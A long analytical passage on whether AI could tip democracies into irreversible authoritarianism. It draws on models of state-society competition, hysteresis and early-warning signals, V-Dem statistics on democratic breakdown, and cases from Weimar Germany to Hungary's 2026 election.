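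A police state doesn't need perfect detection, which may be impossible. With a one per cent error rate, one scan of East Germany would have produced about 160,000 false alarms. If each took an officer a full day to investigate, roughly 700 officers would have been busy for a year, less than one per cent of the Stasi's employees. A second check with the same accuracy would cut every 10,000 false alarms to 100, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first system's, which they wouldn't be if both had learned from the same police files. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a stronger argument when they point out that people change how they talk and move once they know what the system looks for, and that local officials feed it numbers designed to please their superiors. Wrongly accused people also get angry, and a frightened population may hide how angry it is.

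The same product could lead to both of Page's scenarios. A citizen who spends an evening asking an AI model whether the finance minister is lying gives the company that runs it a detailed record of their political doubts. Page therefore says the good scenario depends on AI that serves its individual user, and on enough competition and transparency to prevent companies from slanting the answers. In a country where the government can demand the records, or where everyone uses the same two or three models, citizens may be better informed and also easier to watch.

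Even with those conditions met, better information is not enough to hold officials accountable. Rosie can flag a false expense claim, but a prosecutor, a party or the voters have to punish it. AI tools therefore help most against overload, because they could sort submissions, explain rules to claimants and uncover abuses that human auditors lack time to find. They also make hollow elections somewhat less likely, since informed voters are harder to satisfy with a choice between two approved candidates. They do not restore the leverage people get from their work. They help against a coup only if the public's AI is nearly as capable as the plotters' and can warn people before the plotters act.

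### What the Black Death did to serfdom

Whether citizens end up with Page's first scenario or his second may depend on where they live. *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, a commentary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), links the outcome to how capable a country's institutions are, how strong its civil society is and how it adopts the technology.

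*Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) develops this idea using the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's concept of a critical juncture, a shock that turns a small difference between institutions into a large one. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and the shortage of workers put upward pressure on wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold wages down, and serfdom there grew stronger, while western lords lacked that power and feudalism weakened.

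Nagar and Eaves expect AI to make countries diverge for four reasons. It affects each part of the economy differently, so countries will adapt in different places. It also changes faster than law, so the rules a country had before AI shape what happens first. For example, a 2024 study found that American platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations, because only copyright law required them to act. Access is also very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people remain offline. Finally, governments disagree about what AI is. The Emirates appointed a minister for it, while Britain set up an institute to test it for dangers. Nagar and Eaves propose a general rule that countries diverge more when progress is faster and more concentrated.

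The theory that institutions decide the outcome sounds encouraging for a country with strong courts, a free press and an honest civil service. It fits the survival record of long-established democracies and the evidence on oil, which entrenched autocrats but arrived too late to undo Norway's democracy. But it also implies that some countries will do badly. Because a critical juncture magnifies small differences, a country's present condition doesn't reliably show which way it will go. Lords in eastern and western Europe might have looked much alike in 1340, before the Black Death, but serfdom later declined in the west and tightened in the east.

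The plague is also an imperfect comparison for AI because it made workers scarce, which forced lords to compete for them, whereas AI could make labour abundant. Western Europe had both favourable institutions and a shock that strengthened ordinary people, so this example does not show whether the institutions would have been enough if the shock had made peasants less valuable.

This argument is most persuasive against gradual loss of leverage, where a country has time to spread ownership of AI companies or limit automated policing, and its existing parties and courts will shape whether it does. The argument applies less well to a coup, since a plotter intends to bypass those institutions within hours. Against overload, it could hold or fail. Nagar and Eaves warn that the technical information many governments receive is months or even years behind the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan, who want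 to rely mainly on ordinary policymaking, admit that decades of accumulating veto points have hobbled the American state. Veto points help restrain a president who wants too much power, but they also slow down a legislature trying to protect its courts from a flood of filings.

Nagar and Eaves argue that institutions adapt successfully as a group. In the Industrial Revolution, corporations raised the money to build factories, and British fire insurers made it safer to invest in them. Courts, newspapers and legislatures can similarly support one another, as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. If they came to rely on AI from the same few companies, a single fault or a quiet change of instructions could weaken them all at once.

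## Is there a threshold or only a slope?

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) expresses in equations the idea that small differences between countries can grow into large ones, as they did after the Black Death. Equations help because "breakdown" can mean two different processes. In the first, checks on power weaken a little with each improvement in AI and recover when voters change course. In the second, the only one with a point of no return, checks hold up fairly well until conditions reach a critical value, then collapse and stay collapsed even after voters undo the last few changes.

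### A contest between elites and society

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elites who control the state compete with society, meaning everyone else. Elites build the capacity to tax, police and administer, while society builds the capacity to organise through associations, strikes and protests. Both capacities range from 0 to 1 and shrink unless each side keeps investing in its own. When the two sides fight over the country's income, the elites win if their capacity exceeds society's by more than a random amount, which represents luck.

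The result depends on where a country starts. If society is much stronger than the elites, the elites stop investing and the state withers, as among the clans of Montenegro. If the elites are much stronger, society's capacity falls to zero and the state becomes despotic, as in Prussia. If the two are closely matched, each invests to keep up with the other until both reach full capacity, as in Switzerland. The paper calls this an inclusive state. A 2019 book by the same authors calls the range of balanced positions the "narrow corridor".

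Oddly, this implies that the inclusive state ends up stronger than the despotic one, because a despot with no rival has little reason to build more capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes took about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in Prussia. The Swiss figure is uncertain because they found no historical totals for the cantons' taxes and inferred them from modern ones.

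Three assumptions produce the separate outcomes. One is that extra capacity helps most when the sides are level. Suppose luck can shift the result by the equivalent of up to 1 unit of capacity in either direction, with small shifts likelier than large ones. If a side is level with its opponent, adding 0.1 to its capacity raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 60 per cent. If it is 0.8 behind, the same addition raises its chance only from 2 to 4.5 per cent, so it may well give up. The leader then has less to fear and eases off too. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the model, calls this the discouragement effect.

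They also assume that capacity is harder to build from a low level. A country's first tax office needs surveyors, records and trained staff before it can collect anything, while later offices can copy existing ones. A first trade union is likewise harder to set up than later ones. A side whose capacity falls below a certain level therefore finds it harder to rebuild.

The remaining assumption, in the basic version of the model, is that each generation cares only about its own fight. Acemoglu and Robinson also solved the model for players who look ahead. If these players are patient enough, the weak and despotic outcomes disappear and every starting point leads to the inclusive state, presumably because a side that is behind finds it worth investing for distant victories. So the model has a boundary between freedom and despotism only if people are fairly short-sighted, an assumption that may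 be realistic but could be wrong.

A technology that strengthens the state could therefore move a country with hardly any government into the corridor but push a balanced country out of it. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply this idea to AI that matches people at all decision-making tasks. Governments could use it for surveillance and control and become despotic. If companies and other private groups gained more from it than governments did, the state could instead lose its authority and become what they call an "absent Leviathan".

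### A slide that voters could undo

Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, describe the same rivalry with equations that ecologists use for two species competing for food:

dL/dt = L(1 − L − aS)

dS/dt = S(1 − S − bL)

L is the state's power and S is society's, each between 0 and 1. The left-hand sides are the rates at which they change. Either would grow to 1 if left alone. The number a measures how strongly society holds back the state, and b measures how strongly the state holds back society. (The original has another number for how fast society adjusts, which is set to 1 here.)

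When a and b are both below 1, the state's power settles at L = (1 − a)/(1 − ab) and society's at S = (1 − b)/(1 − ab). Suppose a stays at 0.5 while better surveillance raises b. At b = 0.5, both sides have a power of 0.67. Society's power falls to 0.46 when b reaches 0.7, to 0.18 at 0.9 and to 0.02 at 0.99. Once b is 1 or higher, society's power goes to zero and the state holds all the power.

Here the decline is gradual and reversible. The value b = 1 is a bifurcation point, because the balanced state disappears there, but society's power does not jump. If a new government restricts surveillance and b returns to 0.7, society's power recovers to 0.46.

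It does so only if some of society has survived. S multiplies everything on the right-hand side of its own equation, so a society at exactly zero stays there. A small remnant can regrow, but slowly. With b back at 0.7 and the state near full power, the remnant doubles about every 2.3 units of time, so a society cut to a thousandth of its strength needs roughly ten doublings, or 23 units, to recover. The equations don't fix the length of a unit, which could be a month or a decade. A reformer would therefore want to know how harsh the repression is, how long it has lasted, and whether any independent unions, newspapers or parties remain.

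Kavadar and colleagues restrict the model to cases where balance is the only long-run outcome, and show that the approach to balance becomes very slow as the product ab gets close to 1. They interpret the narrow corridor as this slow approach. But the example they describe as close to the threshold has a = 0.48 and b = 0.55, so ab is only 0.26, and a small disturbance halves in about 2.2 units of time. With a and b both at 0.95, which is close to the threshold, halving takes 27 units. The product is also a poor gauge of danger, since society vanishes in the surveillance example when ab is only 0.5. The paper has no data and doesn't discuss AI, so it cannot show that any real country is near a threshold.

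When a and b are both above 1, a case that Kavadar and colleagues exclude, each side holds the other back more than it holds back itself, and the balance between them becomes unstable. If both numbers are 1.5, the balance point is 0.4 each, but a state that starts at 0.41 against a society at 0.40 ends with all the power. If reformers later cut b to 1.2, the crushed society still shrinks, because it can grow only once b falls below 1. As in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a small lead at the start decides the outcome.

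### A cliff with a higher way back

Mathematicians have a standard equation for a system that collapses at one value and recovers only at another:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The variable x can stand for the overall strength of checks on power. Positive values mean strong checks, negative values mean weak ones, and zero is just the midpoint of the scale. Outside conditions, such as how much the government needs its citizens' work, are represented by r. The middle term, x, is a feedback that makes strong checks stronger and weak checks weaker. The last term stops x from growing forever.

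| Conditions (r) | Where checks settle if they start strong | Where checks settle if they have already failed |
|---|---|---|
| +0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| +0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

A country that starts with strong checks at r = 0 loses some of them as conditions worsen, but at r = −0.38 it still has more than half. A further drop of 0.01 takes r past the critical value of −0.385, where the upper state vanishes, and checks collapse to −1.16. Raising r back to −0.38, or even to its starting value of 0, does almost nothing to restore them. Checks return only when r passes +0.385, so conditions have to become much better than they were at the start.

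This is hysteresis. Without it, people could always restore checks by reversing whatever weakened them. But hysteresis alone doesn't make the loss permanent, because the table's top row shows conditions good enough to restore checks. Someone who believes the loss would be permanent also has to argue that those conditions could never return. AI makes that argument easier than most technologies would, since a government that has learned to run its police and tax offices without people is unlikely to lose that ability.

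Whether there is a threshold depends on how strongly checks support each other. If the middle term is kx instead of x, k measures that strength. For k = 2, the collapse comes at r = −1.09 and the recovery at r = +1.09. For k = 0.5, they come at −0.14 and +0.14. For k = 0 or less, both thresholds disappear, leaving a slope. Courts protect newspapers, and newspapers tell voters when a leader is packing the courts, so k is probably above zero. Lührmann and colleagues found that different kinds of accountability tend to rise and fall together, as one would expect if k is above zero, though a war or an economic crisis could also push them all down at once.

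Wiens and colleagues' evidence on oil also supports this. Resource income helped autocracies last but did not noticeably endanger democracies, so two countries under similar conditions can stay in opposite states, as in the middle rows of the table. This suggests hysteresis but doesn't establish it, because autocracies and democracies differ in many other ways that could explain their different responses to oil.

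The equation also connects the fear of a coup with the fear that citizens will gradually lose their leverage. A balance point lies between the two stable states, and if a shock pushes checks below it, they keep falling to the lower state without another push. The shock needed is 1.00 at r = 0, 0.45 at r = −0.3, and 0.11 at r = −0.38. Slow deterioration that has done little visible harm can therefore allow a coup to succeed that would otherwise have failed.

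### Where AI enters the equations

The arguments about AI correspond to different parts of these equations. A coup changes the starting position but not the other numbers. Hacking an automated army would change the starting position especially sharply because, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, the attacker can gain the forces that the defender loses. Whether the result lasted would depend on a and b. If both were below 1, society would recover from even a very successful coup, unless the plotters could change those numbers once in office, which they would try to do.

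Surveillance and automated policing raise b, while the loss of citizens' leverage lowers a. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives another reason for a to fall: people who pay no tax take less part in politics. With b at 0.7, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the state's power from 0.77 to 0.93 and lowers society's from 0.46 to 0.35. Even with a at zero, society would keep 0.30. In these equations, a state that no longer needs its people leaves them weaker, but it eliminates them as a political force only if it also suppresses them. This result is mildly hopeful, but it follows from how the equations are built, not from observation.

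AI tools that help citizens organise or check officials' claims would raise a and lower b. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, recovery is hardest when a weak society is starting to build capacity, and these tools would make that step easier. Gunitsky and Schneider think dictators will depend on engineers. Those engineers would hold back the ruler, which would keep a above zero, but they might do nothing for anyone else.

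Overload fits these models badly. A court buried in filings is part of the state, so the competition equations would count its failure as a loss of state power and predict that society gains. But citizens would lose one of their main ways of holding officials to account. Any model with one number for the state and one for society has this problem, because courts, legislatures and ombudsmen restrain the government from inside the state. The single-variable equation avoids it by counting all checks together, so that overload lowers r. However, that equation cannot show one check failing while others hold, which is how most crises begin.

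Slow adoption, the sceptics' best argument, changes how fast a, b and r move, but it doesn't remove a threshold if there is one.

### Persuasion, lobbying and the J-curve

Other models examine specific ways AI could change politics. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) considers rulers who can pay to shift public opinion but need a majority for each policy, and who don't know which of two policies they will want next year. If 90 per cent of the public supports the present policy, a ruler who wants to switch has to persuade 40 per cent of the population. If the public is evenly split, switching costs almost nothing. A single ruling elite therefore never moves opinion away from an even split, and the cheaper persuasion gets, the faster it moves people towards one. "Polarization" here means that people are evenly divided on a question, not that they hate each other.

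Competition can reverse the result. When two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is easy for the next government to sway, so the incumbent may prefer a majority too large for the rival to overturn. In the two-period version of the model, suppose that getting the right policy is worth 1 and that shifting a share d of the public costs kd². The rival will then pay for a shift of at most √(1/k). At k = 100 that is 10 percentage points, so a 60 per cent majority is safe. At k = 25 a safe majority is 70 per cent, and at k = 4 it is 100 per cent. If persuasion becomes cheaper still, no majority is safe and the incumbent has no reason to build one. In Kunievsky's simulations of a long contest, very cheap persuasion does bring back the even split.

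The model is a useful warning that rulers might divide people deliberately, but it can't show a democracy passing a point of no return. Kunievsky assumes that the two elites alternate in office, that both need the same resources to persuade people, and that policy always needs majority support. The model therefore doesn't cover the worrying cases, where a government's AI can persuade people with far fewer resources than the opposition needs, or where the government no longer needs a majority.

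A simulation posted on an internet forum tries to put a date on the threshold. In it, AI companies gain power as they improve their models and replace workers. The public takes a year and a half to recognise the problem, and politicians take another two and a half years to legislate, while the companies' lobbying weakens the resulting laws. The simulation multiplies a law's strength by the share that lobbying leaves intact, so a law with a strength of 0.8 that loses 90 per cent of its effect ends up at 0.08. Under the author's main assumptions, the chance to intervene closes around 2027, and AI companies hold 60 per cent of power at some point between 2031 and 2041.

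The author chose the 60 per cent line, so the simulation shows only when assumed growth would cross it, not whether a threshold exists. The author also admits that the lobbying estimate has the least evidence behind it. If lobbying removed 60 per cent of the law's effect instead of 90, the law would be four times as strong. The dates deserve no weight, but the delays are more instructive because they accumulate. On these figures, a country that began losing jobs to AI today would get its first law in four years.

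Two decades ago Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, drew a J-shaped curve with a country's openness along the bottom and its stability up the side. On this curve, closed autocracies are fairly stable, open democracies are more stable, and countries in between are the least stable. In an essay published by the Nepali Times, Bremmer says he now expects AI to flatten the J into a shallow U, making both closed and open countries more fragile. Later, as control over the best models becomes more concentrated, the curve would tilt the other way, making closed countries the most stable.

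Like the cliff equation, the J-curve has two stable ends and an unstable middle. In Bremmer's original version, the dip partly protects democracies, because a leader who wants to close an open country must first take it through a dangerous stretch. But stability is not the same as having checks on power. A democracy that votes out three governments in five years may look unstable even though its checks are working as they should. Bremmer gives no data for the curve's new shape, and most of the essay's evidence of autocratic recovery, such as the crackdowns after the Arab Spring, predates today's AI.

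### Would there be a warning?

If democracies do have a threshold, early warning would help. Researchers who study lakes, climates and fisheries look for critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) explains it with a ball resting in a valley. As the valley flattens, a nudged ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom. Its position also varies more, and each measurement resembles the last more closely, so the change shows up in statistics before the ball escapes.

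In the cliff equation, a small disturbance takes 0.35 units of time to halve at r = 0, 0.81 at −0.3 and 3.6 at −0.38. The political equivalent might be a country where emergency powers used to lapse within three months and now last a year, or where the press takes longer after each crackdown to resume criticising the government.

A gradual slide also produces the warning sign of slower recovery from disturbances. In the competition equations, a disturbance takes 3 units of time to halve when b is 0.7, 7.6 when b is 0.9 and 70 when b is 0.99, although society's decline there is entirely reversible. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reports the same problem in ecology. Recovery slows before some changes that involve no jump, and even in systems that have no threshold. It may not slow before other collapses, including those caused by a large outside shock. A well-planned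 coup is such a shock, so the method would be least useful against the fastest danger.

Recovery speeds up before some shifts. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, showed that when the valley becomes narrower and steeper, the ball moves around less and returns faster, yet becomes more likely to jump out. A government that had grown very good at dispersing protests might look similar, with each disturbance ending sooner than the last, so an analyst watching for slower recovery would conclude that the country was safe.

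Bee colonies provide a recent test under good conditions, because Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) had both mathematical models of how colonies collapse and frequent temperature readings from real hives. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* reports that the models predicted slowing and the readings showed such trends, but the trends were little help in telling colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, though not well. If the same is true of governments, watching whether courts and elections are getting weaker may be more useful than looking for subtle statistical signs that they are about to.

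Political data are also much scarcer. In Proverbio and colleagues' simulations, all the indicators became statistically significant with 10,000 days of data, but the records that beekeepers can realistically collect are usually too short or too sparse. The V-Dem scores that Uhlig and colleagues used are annual and run from 1900 to 2021, so each country has at most 122. Most countries also went through wars, new constitutions or independence in that period, any of which could hide a gradual slowing or look like one.

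Two teams of researchers claim some success with politics. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, examined American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012 and reported slowing and hysteresis in a party's popularity. After a drop, a party did not regain its old support even when it became as attractive as before. But that period had only nine presidential elections, and a party losing its voters is a sign that elections still work. Jochim and Bornholdt (2026), in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics*, simulate a society in which new ideas displace old ones, and find that opinion fragments before a dominant idea falls. They also show that violent events in Chinese and American history cluster in time, which fits their picture of contested transitions but doesn't test whether fragmentation would have given warning of them.

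### The missing measurements

Measuring how far a country is from the edge requires knowing both where the country is and where the edge is. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, made a start on locating countries by having four AI models score the power of state and society in twelve of them, decade by decade, on a scale from 0 to 10. India, for example, ended with about 8.0 for society and 8.5 for the state. The models mostly put countries where Acemoglu and Robinson's book does, but this is weak confirmation because their training data very probably included discussion of the book.

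Their scores for state power are less reassuring, because for most countries changes in them had almost no correlation with changes in the V-Dem measure Songhori used for comparison. The AI models considered the Iranian state of the 1880s weak, for example, while V-Dem put it near the top of the scale because its measure covers only authority over territory. Songhori also drew the edges of the corridor by eye, as an illustration. Nobody can therefore say whether a gap of half a point, like India's, is comfortable or dangerous.

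Finding the edges from history would also be hard. Uhlig and colleagues found that between 1990 and 2020 the most stable regimes were the very democratic and the very autocratic ones, while those in between often changed within about a year. This pattern suggests a threshold between two stable regions, but they also reproduced how far 108 countries moved in those years using a random walk with no thresholds. In that model, each country waits for a random time and then makes a random jump. Early in the twentieth century, there was also a stable region between democracy and autocracy, but it had disappeared by the middle of the century, so an edge fitted to one period might be in the wrong place for the next.

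The largest gap in the evidence is how AI would affect a, b and r. Researchers could estimate how oil income or war shifted those numbers because many countries have experienced one or the other. No country has yet been able to do the work of police, clerks and soldiers without people, so there will be no comparable data on AI until one does.

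## How fast democracies have broken down, and how often they recovered

The history of how democracies have fared under rulers who needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers is still the baseline for judging any claim about AI.

### How many break down

*Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Political freedom was declining substantially in 44 countries and improving in 18. The highest number of countries declining at the same time was 50, in 2021.

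Of the 44 countries in decline, 28 were democracies when it began, and 15 of those (54 per cent) have since become autocracies. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only in the last two years. Without them, the share is 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. But a list of current declines leaves out countries such as Poland and Brazil, where the decline has ended, so it makes the outlook seem worse than it is.

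V-Dem avoided this problem in a January 2025 policy brief that went back to 1900. It found 99 declines that began in democracies, and democracy broke down in roughly 80 per cent of them. Since 1994, it has broken down in 41 of the 49 cases with a known outcome. Only nine democracies in the whole period reversed a decline before breaking down, eight of them in the last 30 years. But in 46 per cent of the declines, democracy broke down and the country then restored it. In roughly a third, democracy broke down and did not soon return.

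The 80 per cent figure is the risk for countries already in serious trouble. V-Dem scores electoral democracy from 0 to 1, and a decline counts only if yearly falls of more than 0.01 add up to more than 0.1, so the figures leave out a government that bends a few rules and then loses office. More than half of today's democracies have had no such decline since 1994. If there were about 90 democracies throughout those 30 years, 41 breakdowns would mean an average risk of 1.5 per cent a year for each democracy, or about one in seven over a decade.

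Democracies that recover from a decline have usually broken down first. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 44 declines between 1900 and 2022 that began in democracies and later turned around. In 39 of them, the country briefly became an autocracy first, and almost all of these countries became democracies again. On average, the turnaround came about five years after the decline began.

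Many recent recoveries have not lasted. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) examines countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, about 80 per cent of them kept their regained level of democracy for at least five years. Since then, nearly 90 per cent have not. The two that did, Mali and Malawi, stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

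Bianchi and colleagues blame this partly on laws and loyalists the old ruler left behind, and partly on new governments that like the powers they inherited. In Zambia, the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous president had jailed, won the 2021 election and decriminalised criticism of the president. His government later stopped opposition parties from organising, and V-Dem now classes Zambia as an autocracy again. Zambia's return to autocracy is poor evidence for a point of no return, because a country that keeps switching between democracy and autocracy isn't stuck in either.

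### What experts can judge

V-Dem relies on expert judgement because much of what matters can't be counted. More than 4,200 scholars and other specialists answer questions such as how hard a government tries to censor the media, mostly on scales from 0 to 4. Several experts rate each country, and a statistical model estimates and corrects for differences between them. The model can adjust for an expert who marks every country harshly, but it would have much more trouble if all the experts became gloomier in the same year, because their scores would fall just as they would in a real decline.

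*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. It used facts that anyone can check, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders get round term limits. The paper suggested that experts who rate democracies may have become more pessimistic. Leaders may also have found ways of weakening democracy that these measures miss.

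Both explanations are plausible. If a businessman friendly to the government buys the main opposition newspaper and softens its coverage, no law changes and nobody goes to jail, but voters learn less. Judging such cases is unavoidably subjective. In early 2026, after the US Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10 per cent tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues describe this as circumventing the court, but a lawyer could say he obeyed the ruling and used another power.

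The dispute matters more for the worldwide trend than for the famous breakdowns, because recognizing that soldiers have locked a parliament doesn't require an expert. The trend also depends on whether one averages across countries or people. The average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995, but the population-weighted average, in which large countries such as India count for more, is back to its 1978 level.

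### Why rich democracies have survived

Wealth is one of the best predictors of whether a democracy will last. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi examined 135 countries between 1950 and 1990 and found that no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level in 1975. In related work with two colleagues, they put the yearly chance of collapse at 12 per cent for democracies with incomes below $1,000 and at 1 per cent for those between $4,000 and $6,000.

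The 32 democracies above the Argentine level had lasted a combined 736 years without a collapse. By a standard rule of thumb, the risk could still have been as high as 0.4 per cent a year (3 ÷ 736), which adds up to about a one-in-three chance of collapse over a century.

Later research has mostly supported the link between wealth and survival. Daniel Treisman concluded in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023) that the recent rate of breakdown was not unusual and that the historical record implied a very low risk for the United States. Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao argued in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) that backsliding need not end in breakdown, and that wealth and long experience of democracy protect a country. These findings are compatible with V-Dem's 80 per cent, because a rich democracy can be very unlikely to backslide far in any given year but still be in great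 danger if it does.

Hungary is a possible exception. It is well above the Argentine level, yet V-Dem has classed it as an autocracy since 2018. But Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which parties lose elections, so whether Hungary was an exception depended on whether its prime minister, Viktor Orbán, would lose office when most voters wanted him to go.

### Leaders who moved quickly

President Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later, after a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg signed a decree suspending civil liberties. On 23 March, parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without it. The main legal checks were gone 52 days after Hitler's appointment, and by mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

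The March law needed a two-thirds majority, so other parties could have stopped it. But the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, stormtroopers filled the building, and the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. Nobody inside Germany removed Hitler, and his rule ended with military defeat in 1945.

Alberto Fujimori had been president of Peru for less than two years when he closed Congress and suspended the courts on 5 April 1992. The army backed him, and so did most Peruvians, who were tired of economic crisis and a guerrilla war. Other governments pressured him into holding elections for a new Congress that November, but he kept control for eight more years. He lost power in 2000, after a television channel showed a video of his intelligence chief bribing an opposition congressman. The chief had filmed his own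 bribes, and the video got out because other people had access to his archive.

In Tunisia, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament on 25 July 2021. Soldiers kept members out of the building, whereas legislators in Seoul in 2024 got in and voted to lift martial law. Saied then ruled by decree and introduced a new constitution. Elections resumed in 2022, which raised Tunisia's democracy score for a while, but Nord and colleagues call this recovery "technical". Most parties boycotted the elections, which were held to make Saied's rule look legitimate.

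These three leaders already held office, and the army supported or at least accepted what each of them did. Speed helped them because opponents had little time to organise, but it did not determine how long they stayed in power. After closing Congress, Fujimori ruled for less time than many leaders who moved towards autocracy gradually.

Democracies rarely decline as fast as the United States recently has without a military coup. The United States scored 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which covers courts, legislatures and civil liberties as well as elections. Most of the drop came in the last year, and the data contain only six larger one-year falls since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth was in Tunisia. A fall as large as the American one took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in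 Turkey.

The American figure depends heavily on expert judgement. The score for Congress's ability to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the scores for elections barely moved because V-Dem updates many of them only in election years. Nord and colleagues still class the country as a democracy, so its decline does not yet contradict Treisman's low estimate of the risk of breakdown. But Treisman based that estimate on a record in which rich democracies rarely changed this quickly.

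### Leaders who took years

Erdoğan became prime minister in 2003 and won a series of competitive elections. After part of the army attempted a coup in 2016, his government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of judges. The next year, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that gave the president much more power. Opposition candidates could still win cities. Ekrem İmamoğlu won Istanbul in 2019 and 2024, but police arrested him in March 2025 as he prepared to run for president. V-Dem no longer lists Turkey among the countries in decline, because Turkey is now a stable autocracy.

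Hugo Chávez took office in Venezuela in 1999, replaced the constitution within a year, and in 2004 had his allies enlarge the Supreme Court and fill the new seats. In 2015, under his successor, Nicolás Maduro, the opposition won two-thirds of the legislature, but the court blocked nearly everything the new majority tried to do. In July 2024, opposition volunteers collected tally sheets from most polling stations that showed Maduro had lost the presidential election badly. The electoral council declared him the winner anyway, and the army backed him. American forces captured him in January 2026, and his vice-president took over.

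Voters in both countries had several chances to stop the backsliding. In Turkey, a majority kept supporting Erdoğan for years, so the early elections worked as a check, but the opposition lost them. Venezuelans voted against their government twice, but by then it controlled the court and the electoral council and had the army's loyalty. Opponents of backsliding therefore have to win over the public before the people who count votes and enforce the results stop doing so honestly, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

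### What Poland and Brazil could repair

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015. It refused to recognise judges the previous parliament had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, replaced them with its own, and gave a minister the right to hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters. In 2023, it lost an election to a broad coalition led by Donald Tusk. Poland's democracy weakened over those eight years but did not break down, because the opposition could still win and PiS left office after losing.

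After Tusk won, the Tribunal obstructed his attempt to take politics out of public broadcasting, and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, tried to stop his reform of the Tribunal. Tusk's government could purge the Tribunal quickly only by breaking the rules it wanted to restore. At the end of 2025, Poland's score was well above its low point but still below its 2015 level. This resembles hysteresis, since removing the party that caused the decline did not fully reverse it.

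In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro attacked the press, the courts and the voting system during his term, and gave many government posts to military officers. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by a coalition of nine parties, beat him in the 2022 election. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to join a plan to keep him in power. Their refusal probably mattered as much as the vote. The courts barred Bolsonaro from office and convicted him of attempting a coup, and he began his prison sentence in November 2025.

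Brazil's recovery was also incomplete. Bianchi and colleagues point out that many Brazilians still believe Bolsonaro's false claim of a rigged election, and that prosecuting senior officers has damaged relations between the government and the armed forces. Neither country's democracy broke down, however, and their leaders had been in office for eight years and four years, compared with sixteen for Orbán.

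### Hungary votes Orbán out

Viktor Orbán returned to power in Hungary in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, enough to change the constitution. His party, Fidesz, wrote a new constitution, filled the courts and state agencies with loyalists, and took control of public broadcasting. Hungary's score for liberal democracy fell by 0.45, the largest drop of any decline that followed a period of stability and was still under way in 2025.

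Fidesz lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026. The Tisza party, led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of 199 seats, according to n-tv's *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental* (2026). Turnout was 79 per cent, up from 69.6 per cent in 2022. Parliament elected Magyar prime minister on 9 May.

The electoral system that had kept Fidesz dominant worked against it in 2026. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, notes that Fidesz turned 54 per cent of the vote into 67.8 per cent of the seats in 2022, and that Tisza turned 54 per cent into 70 per cent in 2026. The system heavily favours the largest party, so it protected Orbán only while that party was Fidesz. He could tilt the media and the rules, but he still needed more votes than his rival, and he left office when he didn't get them.

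The new government then used its own two-thirds majority to dismantle Orbán's system. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office and applied the limit retroactively, which in practice bars Orbán from returning, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. On 13 July, parliament voted 139 to six to amend the constitution again and remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's party had chosen. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that the government had also suspended the public broadcaster's news service and closed an agency that Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics. Sulyok could have prolonged the fight, but within days he signed the amendment that ended his term.

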